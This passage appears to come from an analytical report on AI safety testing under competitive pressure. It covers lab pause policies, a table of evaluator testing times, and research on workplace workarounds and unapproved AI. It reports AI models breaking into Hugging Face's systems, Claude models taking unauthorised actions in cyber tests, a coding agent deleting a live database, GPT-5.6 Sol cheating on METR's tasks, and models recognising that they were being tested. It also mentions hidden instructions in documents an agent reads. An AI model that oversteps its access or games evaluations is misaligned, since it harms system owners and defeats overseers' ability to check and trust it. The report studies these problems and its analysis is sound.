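One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. By this account, some safety evidence arrives too late for the model it concerns.

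The company also said that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first, and that action on AI safety had been slow. It thought that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". That problem would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors, so rivalry explains only part of the revision.

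The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, focuses on competition between developers. Anthropic describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The revision therefore suggests that Anthropic expects competition to make a long pause by one company unworkable, but it is poor evidence that competition has already cut short a particular test.

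A company has a fair reason to change the rule in advance. If it leaves a promise in place that it can't fulfil, it will probably break the promise under pressure, when it has the least time to think about what should replace it. But if rivals know that the company will continue if they do, it becomes more reasonable for them to continue too. Each company can then cite its rivals as a reason to continue, and delay remains a large disadvantage for all of them.

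Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that can largely automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. That fits the release-time model, since a company well ahead of its rivals loses less by waiting.

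Anthropic's second commitment is to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic at least matches their overall risk reduction. However, Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The policy also allows it to pause at other times, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

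If Anthropic releases a model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. Managers can still release a model under competitive pressure, but these requirements make it harder to hide that they did.

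Delay is still possible despite competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned training run for such models remained on hold. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be dangerous. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

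OpenAI, a leading developer, did slow down while its rivals carried on, at least after a serious incident and for part of its work. To make such delays easier, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers and government measures that change their incentives. If these steps eased the pressure on all the developers at once, each could test for longer.

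## How long AI companies have tested their models

If competition shortens safety testing, the dates of past releases should show some sign of it. Companies seldom publish how long their own staff tested a model, so most of the known dates come from tests by outsiders. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. Chen had an AI model do the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results.

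Many of the dates come from METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents. Companies give METR free access to their models, but it accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also appear often. Apollo Research is a private evaluator.

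The table extends Chen's list to November 2026, adding dates from METR's (2026) summaries for Claude Mythos 5 and later models and from SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o comes from the Washington Post. The figures for GPT-4 and for some testers of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, come from the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

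| Model and release | Tester | First access to release | Time spent testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Staff and outside experts | At most about 7 months | About 6 months | Chen; The Decoder |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | Chen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks | Not stated | Chen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff | Does not apply | 1 week for tests of severe risks | The Washington Post |
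| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly 1 week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days | Chen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or 3 weeks | Chen |
| o3, April 2025 | Other testers | Not stated | Days | The Decoder |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Chen; METR |
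| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 2 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | 12 days | Not stated; no formal assessment | Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | Chen |
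| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Not stated | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not stated | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | At least 47 days | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days to the final report | SecureBio |

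The table is incomplete even for the models it includes. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists cybersecurity tests by CAISI, AISI and the security company Irregular, and tests by Apollo of whether the model deliberately underperforms. With SecureBio, that makes at least five outside testers, and Chen found the length of testing for only one of them. OpenAI's staff also ran their own tests, so a short period of outside testing does not mean that the model had little testing overall.

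### Comparing the same testers over time

Sources also count time differently. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR described it as "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may be right. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release but tested for three weeks.

Comparing each tester with itself over time removes some of this noise. METR had about a week for each of the three models it tested between September 2024 and February 2025. Its time rose in spring 2025 to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Two weeks is ten business days, half of what the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most systemic risks.

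METR wrote down its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, 47 days before launch. This was METR's longest lead for any model in the table, but METR tested an early snapshot, and a long lead does not indicate much about how closely the tested version matched the final one.

AISI's time with Anthropic's models, by contrast, seems to have shrunk. It had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic then left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models. The reason may not have been a lack of time, since Anthropic had shortly before paused outside cybersecurity tests after several incidents, one of them during AISI's own testing.

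The steep fall in testing time from months to days depends largely on GPT-4, the first row of the table. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and rivals were racing to compete with it. Without that row, the testing periods rise and fall between a few days and several weeks.

The number of days of testing is also a poor measure of how much a tester learned. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented it with its own tests. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access, which could make a testing window before each release matter less.

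Of the cases in the table, Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 most clearly shows a lack of time preventing an assessment. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little more without new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. More time would have helped only if Apollo could also have designed tests that the model did not recognise.

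### Launches under time pressure

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, The New York Times described an internal Google presentation about a "Green Lane" for AI products. The Green Lane was meant to get the employees who check whether products are fair and ethical to approve them faster. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. The plan seems to have included both more efficient checks and a lower standard for approval.

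Google opened Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, to the public that March. The newspaper reported in April that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director edited the risk document and removed their recommendation against launching. The director told the newspaper that the edits corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates. The reviewers had given their opinion before the launch, so Bard went ahead because they lacked the power to stop it, not because review was slow.

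OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 fits the hypothesis better. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed its tests for severe risks into one week to meet the launch date, and planned the launch party before it knew the results. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside red-teamers had been working with versions of the model since early March, so the testing lasted ten weeks if their work is counted, or one week if only OpenAI's tests for severe risks are.

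Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a late safety warning. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior safety staff told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people create bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the company's red team, which was at a security conference in California, started testing in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video.

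The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours so that the model could launch on time. Amodei recalled answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little later than planned. Amodei called the brief delay "painful" because of the competition. Much of this account comes from Amodei, who had an interest in telling it. If it is accurate, a leading company delayed a release for a few days of testing while it was raising billions of dollars. The episode is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a test needed another three months.

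Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Eight people whom the newspaper described as familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to The Decoder, some of them blamed the wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangers emerged only after months of testing.

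METR had two to three weeks with o3, which was about to come out when the newspaper published its report. Both accounts can be true if other testers had less time or started later. But "days" describes only part of the testing, and the people who spoke to the newspaper may have had the worst conditions.

More specifically, the report criticized how OpenAI had carried out a commitment to build specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help with misuse, such as making a biological weapon. Such testing takes custom data, extra training and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

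If sound practice required the same test for the newer models, OpenAI took on safety debt by releasing them without it. Lack of time is only one possible reason for skipping the test, which also costs money and requires scarce experts. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such extra training, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

### Late and missing system cards

Companies have released some models without first publishing a report on their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

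The problem continued in 2026, when gentic.news reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without safety documentation and had probably done something similar with GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI did publish a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the Pro version probably uses the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer. If so, much of the card applies to both. But more computing power can make a model better at dangerous tasks, so the Thinking version's scores may understate what the Pro version can do.

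A card may be missing because the company skipped tests, because staff finished testing but were slow to write it up, or because managers decided not to publish. When outsiders start relying on the model, they cannot tell which of these happened.

Even a card published on time can need revision. Six days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to explain how the alignment tests related to the model's training. It also expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. Thirteen days later, it corrected scores from a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings.

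### Testers' complaints in July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* collected complaints from outside testers soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some said they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. METR had two weeks to test the September models, which seems to conflict with these complaints, but the testers spoke before those releases and most of them probably worked for other organisations.

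Days of access can also overstate how much testing is possible. Several testers often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send. If five groups share one connection equally, each can run only as many tests in ten days as it could alone in two. Harder tests also use more computing power, so each group may be able to run fewer of them.

Testing also has costs other than computing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test around serious, unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

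Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed much of this on outside testing being voluntary. Companies choose which evaluators to let in, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this led to short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks. If he is right, faster tests alone would not give evaluators much more time, because companies would still decide how much time to allow.

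METR's capacity is also limited. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may publish measurements some time after a model's release or skip a model entirely. Even if a company offered every evaluator two months, some would still be too busy to use the time.

### What the companies reply

OpenAI's main answer to the Financial Times was that automation lets it do more testing in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The scale of some automated tests supports this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, well above the roughly 30,000 outputs needed to catch a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. The model triggered about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI acknowledges that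 the model's ability to recognise tests limits what the results show.

A former employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. The company replied that the two were nearly identical, but readers cannot verify this.

Companies also argue that small updates need less testing. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how this can be reasonable. METR had spent three weeks on GPT-5 and concluded that a similar but slightly better model was unlikely to pose the two risks it had studied: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI agents surviving on their own outside human control. It then had to check whether the new model was only slightly better than GPT-5.

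METR's main measure was the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR also looked through the model's reasoning. OpenAI assured METR that the training had given the model no incentive to hide that reasoning, but METR did not verify this. METR finished in two weeks and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

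This argument depends on a test that can distinguish a small step from a large one, which METR's test has not done reliably since. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In its June report, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success, but trusted neither figure. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model and access to its raw reasoning, so poor access was not the main obstacle.

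METR had a similar problem with Mythos 5 that month. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought both models were unlikely to fully automate AI research, partly because of general trends and information from their developers. It said a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

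Another way to save time is to make the safeguards stricter than they need to be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company did this with Fable 5 so it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The model's filters pass some questions, including harmless ones, to a less capable model, though on average they act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Skipping weeks of fine-tuning the filters means users get worse answers to some harmless questions, which seems better than weak protection. This approach works only for dangers that the company already knows how to filter.

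Companies can also start with a small group of users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview for trusted partners, which the US government had requested. But OpenAI objected to making such government access the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from other users, including people who defend computer systems. GPT-6 Astra also came out in stages, but paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days of the first organisations, according to The Next Web (2026). A preview of a few days can reveal common faults but not ones that take weeks to appear.

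Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, also criticised the focus on the final days before launch. He argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. If so, outside testing would have to begin during training, because a longer wait before release would not prevent harm that happens earlier.

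### The slowdowns of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down after a test result as well as an incident. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had done so well in evaluations over the previous few days that OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests of safeguards. Eleven days later, it announced the two-week training pause described earlier.

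That pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. The monitoring it added uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

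Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety for the first time. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had highlighted how urgent they were. OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause if a model reached the highest threshold, and that commitment may have helped change the schedule. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

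On 31 August, Anthropic reported its own pauses in testing and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that July. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

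Pausing the outside tests made sense while their set-ups were insecure, but evaluators stopped looking for dangerous cyber abilities in new models during the pause. The training pause did not cause a long gap in releases, since Anthropic brought out Mythos 5.1 the day after it described the pause.

Both companies' August pauses followed incidents or alarming results, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a routine test runs late. Outsiders also have to rely largely on the companies' own descriptions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about how they manage the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. These slowdowns would be much better evidence if the companies published dates for each paused project and for the tests it was waiting for.

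An earlier slowdown at Anthropic is a closer example of slow review. By spring 2026, its teams were producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks models practice on during training, faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments where a model could earn a high score by cheating, but a person had to decide each case, and staff couldn't fix or remove the flawed environments fast enough. The company also discovered that misconfigured software had trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to conceal their actual reasoning.

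In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before training resumed on it. During the freeze, it flagged problems such as cheating and broken tasks in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

This resembles the queue at the insurer's review desk, except that unreviewed work kept entering the product while the reviewers fell behind. The freeze cleared some of that safety debt, but not all of it, and delayed other work. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

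## How people get around slow approval

Senior managers had to decide on the releases described so far. In an ordinary company, following safety procedures often depends on smaller decisions by employees, such as whether to wait for their own login or borrow a colleague's. An employee who finds the official process too slow can often get the job done another way, and the company may never find out. Researchers were studying such workarounds in offices and hospitals long before companies had AI agents to approve.

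### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security rules. Whether they complied depended mainly on how following a rule would benefit or burden them, and on how they thought it would benefit or burden the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that each rule uses up some of an employee's willingness to make an effort, and that the employee stops complying when it runs out.

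Suppose a claims handler at the insurer will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a week, and password resets and training reminders already take 18. Requesting permission to use an AI tool takes another 10, so the handler skips the request, though it may matter more than all the rest. The company could get more of these requests by requiring fewer password resets, even without making the request faster. These numbers are invented, and 17 interviews can't show how much time anyone will actually tolerate.

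*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that ignoring security advice is often rational. One of its examples is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes each per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow would waste more time than it saved, even if it prevented every such attack.

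The calculation assumes that the advice protects the people who follow it. At the insurer, a leaked medical letter mainly hurts the customer, so an employee may gain by skipping a two-week review even if the harm to others outweighs that gain. The calculation also requires a known attack rate, which a company trying out a new AI agent does not have.

### Borrowed logins

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of one multinational company. Most cared about security, and 108 said they took active steps to protect sensitive information. When they thought they could not follow an official rule, many made up their own version of it, which the researchers call shadow security. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, admitting that this was imperfect but quicker.

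Slowness was a common reason for working around security rules. Forty-seven people described rules that slowed down their main work, and 38 had improvised because IT support was slow to respond or access took too long to set up. Thirteen mentioned employees using each other's accounts while they waited. One described a new colleague who used other people's logins for about four months and got access only when about to leave.

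The interviewers did not encourage people to admit breaking rules, so these counts may be too low. But the participants had answered an invitation in a company newsletter and may not have been typical. Line managers tended to go along with the workarounds because they also cared more about getting the work done.

### Barcodes on medicines

A hospital barcode check takes seconds, but nurses do it many times in a shift. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer gives a warning if they do not match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses give out medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of computer logs from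 four hospitals.

Researchers found 15 types of workaround that nurses used when barcode checks on medicines slowed them down. Some nurses left out a step, such as scanning the patient. Others recorded a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. Some stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or wore them on their sleeves, so that they could scan without going to the bed. High-risk medicines needed a second nurse's confirmation, which that nurse sometimes gave without looking. The researchers identified 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands and too few staff.

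According to the logs, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. They had to give a reason each time. The table shows how often some of these reasons appeared.

| Recorded reason | Overrides of the medicine check | Overrides of the patient check |
|---|---|---|
| Scan failed, no further detail | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
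| Check did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning slower or harder than another method | 35 | 12 |

Nurses blamed a slow or difficult procedure for only about one in 900 of the medicine overrides. This suggests that faulty barcodes and equipment led to far more overrides than impatience did.

But the logs miss many workarounds. A nurse who scans a spare barcode on a doorframe leaves a record that looks normal, and few people would tell their employer that they skipped a check to save time. Using all their sources, Koppel and colleagues linked slow or difficult procedures to 14 of the 15 types of workaround. They caution that the recorded reasons do not show how common each cause is. The checks did prevent mistakes when nurses used them. In one year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

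*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a later Dutch study, gives better evidence about workload. Observers accompanied 272 nurses in four hospitals and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 times a nurse gave a medicine. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. If nurses on the less busy shifts used workarounds half the time, for example, those on the busier shifts would use them about 85% of the time.

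The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 10.8, and wards with more patients per nurse may differ in other ways. Still, it makes sense that people with less time skip more checks. A faster scanner would remove only part of the time pressure, because much of it comes from staffing.

### Unapproved AI at work

Employees can get around a slow approval process for AI by opening a chatbot in a browser. Companies call the use of tools they have not approved "shadow AI". Estimates of how common it is vary widely. A 2025 survey of 5,200 office workers by the security company 1Password put it at 27%, according to Particle.news's *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) puts it at 52%.

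For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. In a summary of the US results, KPMG (2025) reports that 44% of the US workers surveyed had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines. This figure includes people who misused an approved tool.

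The software company Merge asked about slow approval more directly in *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026), an online survey of 1,500 full-time US employees at companies with 100 to 10,000 staff. The survey ran for five days in July and excluded people in IT and security jobs. It found that 28% skipped asking for permission because their IT department's approval process was so slow.

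Managers describe a bigger problem. Kutch (2026), in *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*, reports on a May 2026 survey of 548 US directors and executives for the automation company Zapier. In it, 52% thought employees widely bypassed the rules to deploy or change AI workflows faster, and another 27% thought this happened in particular teams. These executives were judging other people's behaviour, and the question seems to have suggested speed as the motive.

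Merge and Zapier market software to companies with this problem, so they benefit from high figures. People who answer online surveys may also use AI more than their colleagues. Merge's 28% is better evidence than the executives' guesses because employees described their own behaviour, but it is still a rough estimate.

Many employees would risk security to work faster. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) covers a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and US by the security company BlackFog. According to TechIntelPro, 60% would accept the security risks of unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines. Among top executives, 69% put speed before security.

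### How an agent ends up with too much access

An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot puts whatever they type into it at risk. An agent can put much more at risk, depending on the permissions its developers give it. Suppose the insurer's agent tells customers whether the company has paid their claims. It needs to read one field in one database, and only for the customer it is talking to.

No such narrow permission exists yet, so the developer has to request it and explain what data the agent will read. The database's owner must agree, a security reviewer must approve, and an administrator must create a new account. When the insurer's review desk gets 9.5 requests a month, the review alone takes two months on average. If testing then shows that the agent also needs the payment date, the developer has to ask again.

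Meanwhile, the developer has a login that can read and change every claim file. Copying it into the agent's settings takes a minute, and the agent is ready for a demonstration that afternoon. The developer may intend to replace the login later, but because the agent works, nobody is reminded to do it. Replacing the login would still take two months and might break features that now rely on the extra access. Once the developer changes jobs, perhaps nobody remembers which login the agent uses.

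If the agent serves 50 customers a day and the insurer holds 200,000 files, the narrow permission could expose 50 files in a day, while the broad one could expose all 200,000. An employee with the same login could never open that many by hand, but an agent could, by mistake or because an attacker hid instructions in a document it read. Broad permissions can also let an agent destroy data, as happened in 2025 when a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database.

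The principal of this safety debt is the work of setting up the narrow account. Interest builds up whenever the team adds a feature that uses the extra access, because they will have to rebuild that feature before they can remove the access.

Human employees have followed much the same steps. Employees interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues borrowed logins while waiting for their own, and 19 of them worried that the company was not managing access properly. One said that five or six people who had left the business or moved within it still had a password.

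Surveys suggest similar habits are common with AI. Merge found that 47% of employees connect to AI tools with a personal login or access token (a digital key) instead of access that the IT department set up. In the BlackFog survey, 51% linked unapproved tools to other work systems without IT approval. Companies may not notice. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 750 business leaders, estimates that 21.1% of organisations cannot account for what unapproved agents are doing.

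These figures don't measure how many agents have more access than they need, or how often slow approval was the reason. Developers may also choose a broad permission because they don't yet know what the agent will have to do, and faster approval would help less in that case. If access expired automatically, someone would at least have to request it again.

### Why people approve without reading

A company can instead make an agent ask the person using it before each action. That avoids the review queue, but the person has to answer many small requests. Suppose a developer's agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and each request takes 15 seconds to read properly. That adds up to 50 minutes of reading a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the developer will see one about every 50 working days, after roughly 42 hours of reading.

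By Herley's reasoning, reading the approval requests is worthwhile for the developer only if approving the harmful action would take up more than 42 hours of the developer's time. If the action would delete the customer database, the company would pay for 42 hours of reading to prevent it. But the developer has other work to finish today and, on most days, loses nothing by clicking "approve".

Habit makes careful reading even less likely. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too, and may barely look at it. Herley described a similar problem with the warnings browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. He knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and cited research in which people learned to ignore warnings that kept appearing without a real threat. In a related case, Anthropic's reviewers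 dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

Unread approvals also make it look as if the developer checked every action, like the second nurse who confirms a medicine without looking. Managers who rely on the approval record may give the agent more freedom than they would if nobody had been asked to approve anything. Making each approval faster would do little to prevent this, since approving already takes only a click.

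### Other reasons for going around the rules

Some employees avoid the official tools because the alternatives are better. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Of those who had AI tools from their employer, 88% also used personal ones for work. These people were 1.7 times as likely to report saving a lot of time as people who used only company tools. In another survey, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees had approved tools but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

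Faster approval would make little difference to people who already have an approved tool and dislike it, though it might help indirectly if the tool is poor because the company is slow to approve better ones. Gartner's figure does not show how many employers had forbidden personal tools.

Other employees may not know of any rule. In Merge's survey, 73% said their company had no formal, enforced policy on access to AI. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of Gillespie and colleagues' research, only 40% of people had a workplace with a policy or guidance on generative AI. People who have never heard of an approval process are not avoiding it because it is slow, so clearer rules would help them more than faster reviews, although those who then started asking for approval would lengthen the queue.

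Some employees have no approval process at all, which is worse than having a slow one. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the careers website Resume Now. In that survey, 41% had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer, while 76% used tools they had found themselves. In the BlackFog survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

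Managers may also tolerate or even want shortcuts such as skipping a review. In the Zapier survey, 41% of executives said their company aimed to move fast and refine its rules along the way, even if that risked breaking compliance requirements.

People can also avoid company tools without saving any time. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a subsidiary of SAP, more than half of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributed this to fear of what would happen if the tools worked too well.

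The 28% in Merge's survey is probably the closest estimate of how many employees faster approval could directly affect, though some of them will have other reasons for not asking. In the same survey, 57% said they would use AI more at work if IT provided access faster. But these employees might use the newly approved tools alongside unapproved ones, since most people with company AI in Gartner's survey also used personal tools.

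## How prototypes become production systems and the debt grows

Some systems never have a launch that anybody has to approve. Suppose the insurer's developers first run their agent as a trial, in which 20 employees ask it about invented claims. The company sensibly exempts trials from review, because a wrong answer about an invented claim hurts nobody. The employees like the agent, so their managers give it access to real claims, and colleagues ask to join. If the group grows by 10% each week, it will have about 2,800 members after a year, without any one week's growth looking like a launch.

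Other teams then start to use the agent's output. The fraud department reads its claim summaries every night, and the finance department copies them into a forecast. The agent's developers may not know about either use. When the developers move to the company's next product, the agent keeps its "trial" label and the powerful login they gave it for the first demonstration. It now needs the full two-week review and repairs that do not break the forecast.

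Slow review makes the trial label more attractive. If a product has to wait two months for review while a trial can run immediately, a busy manager has a good reason to keep calling the agent a trial. Safety debt can build up this way without anyone breaking a rule.

### Why throwaway code stays

*Big Ball of Mud*, a late-1990s essay by the programmers Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder, compares quick code to a temporary shed that the homeowner never gets round to replacing. Programmers often write such code because they are short of time, and promise themselves a better version later, but according to the essay, "all too often, time is never found for this follow up work."

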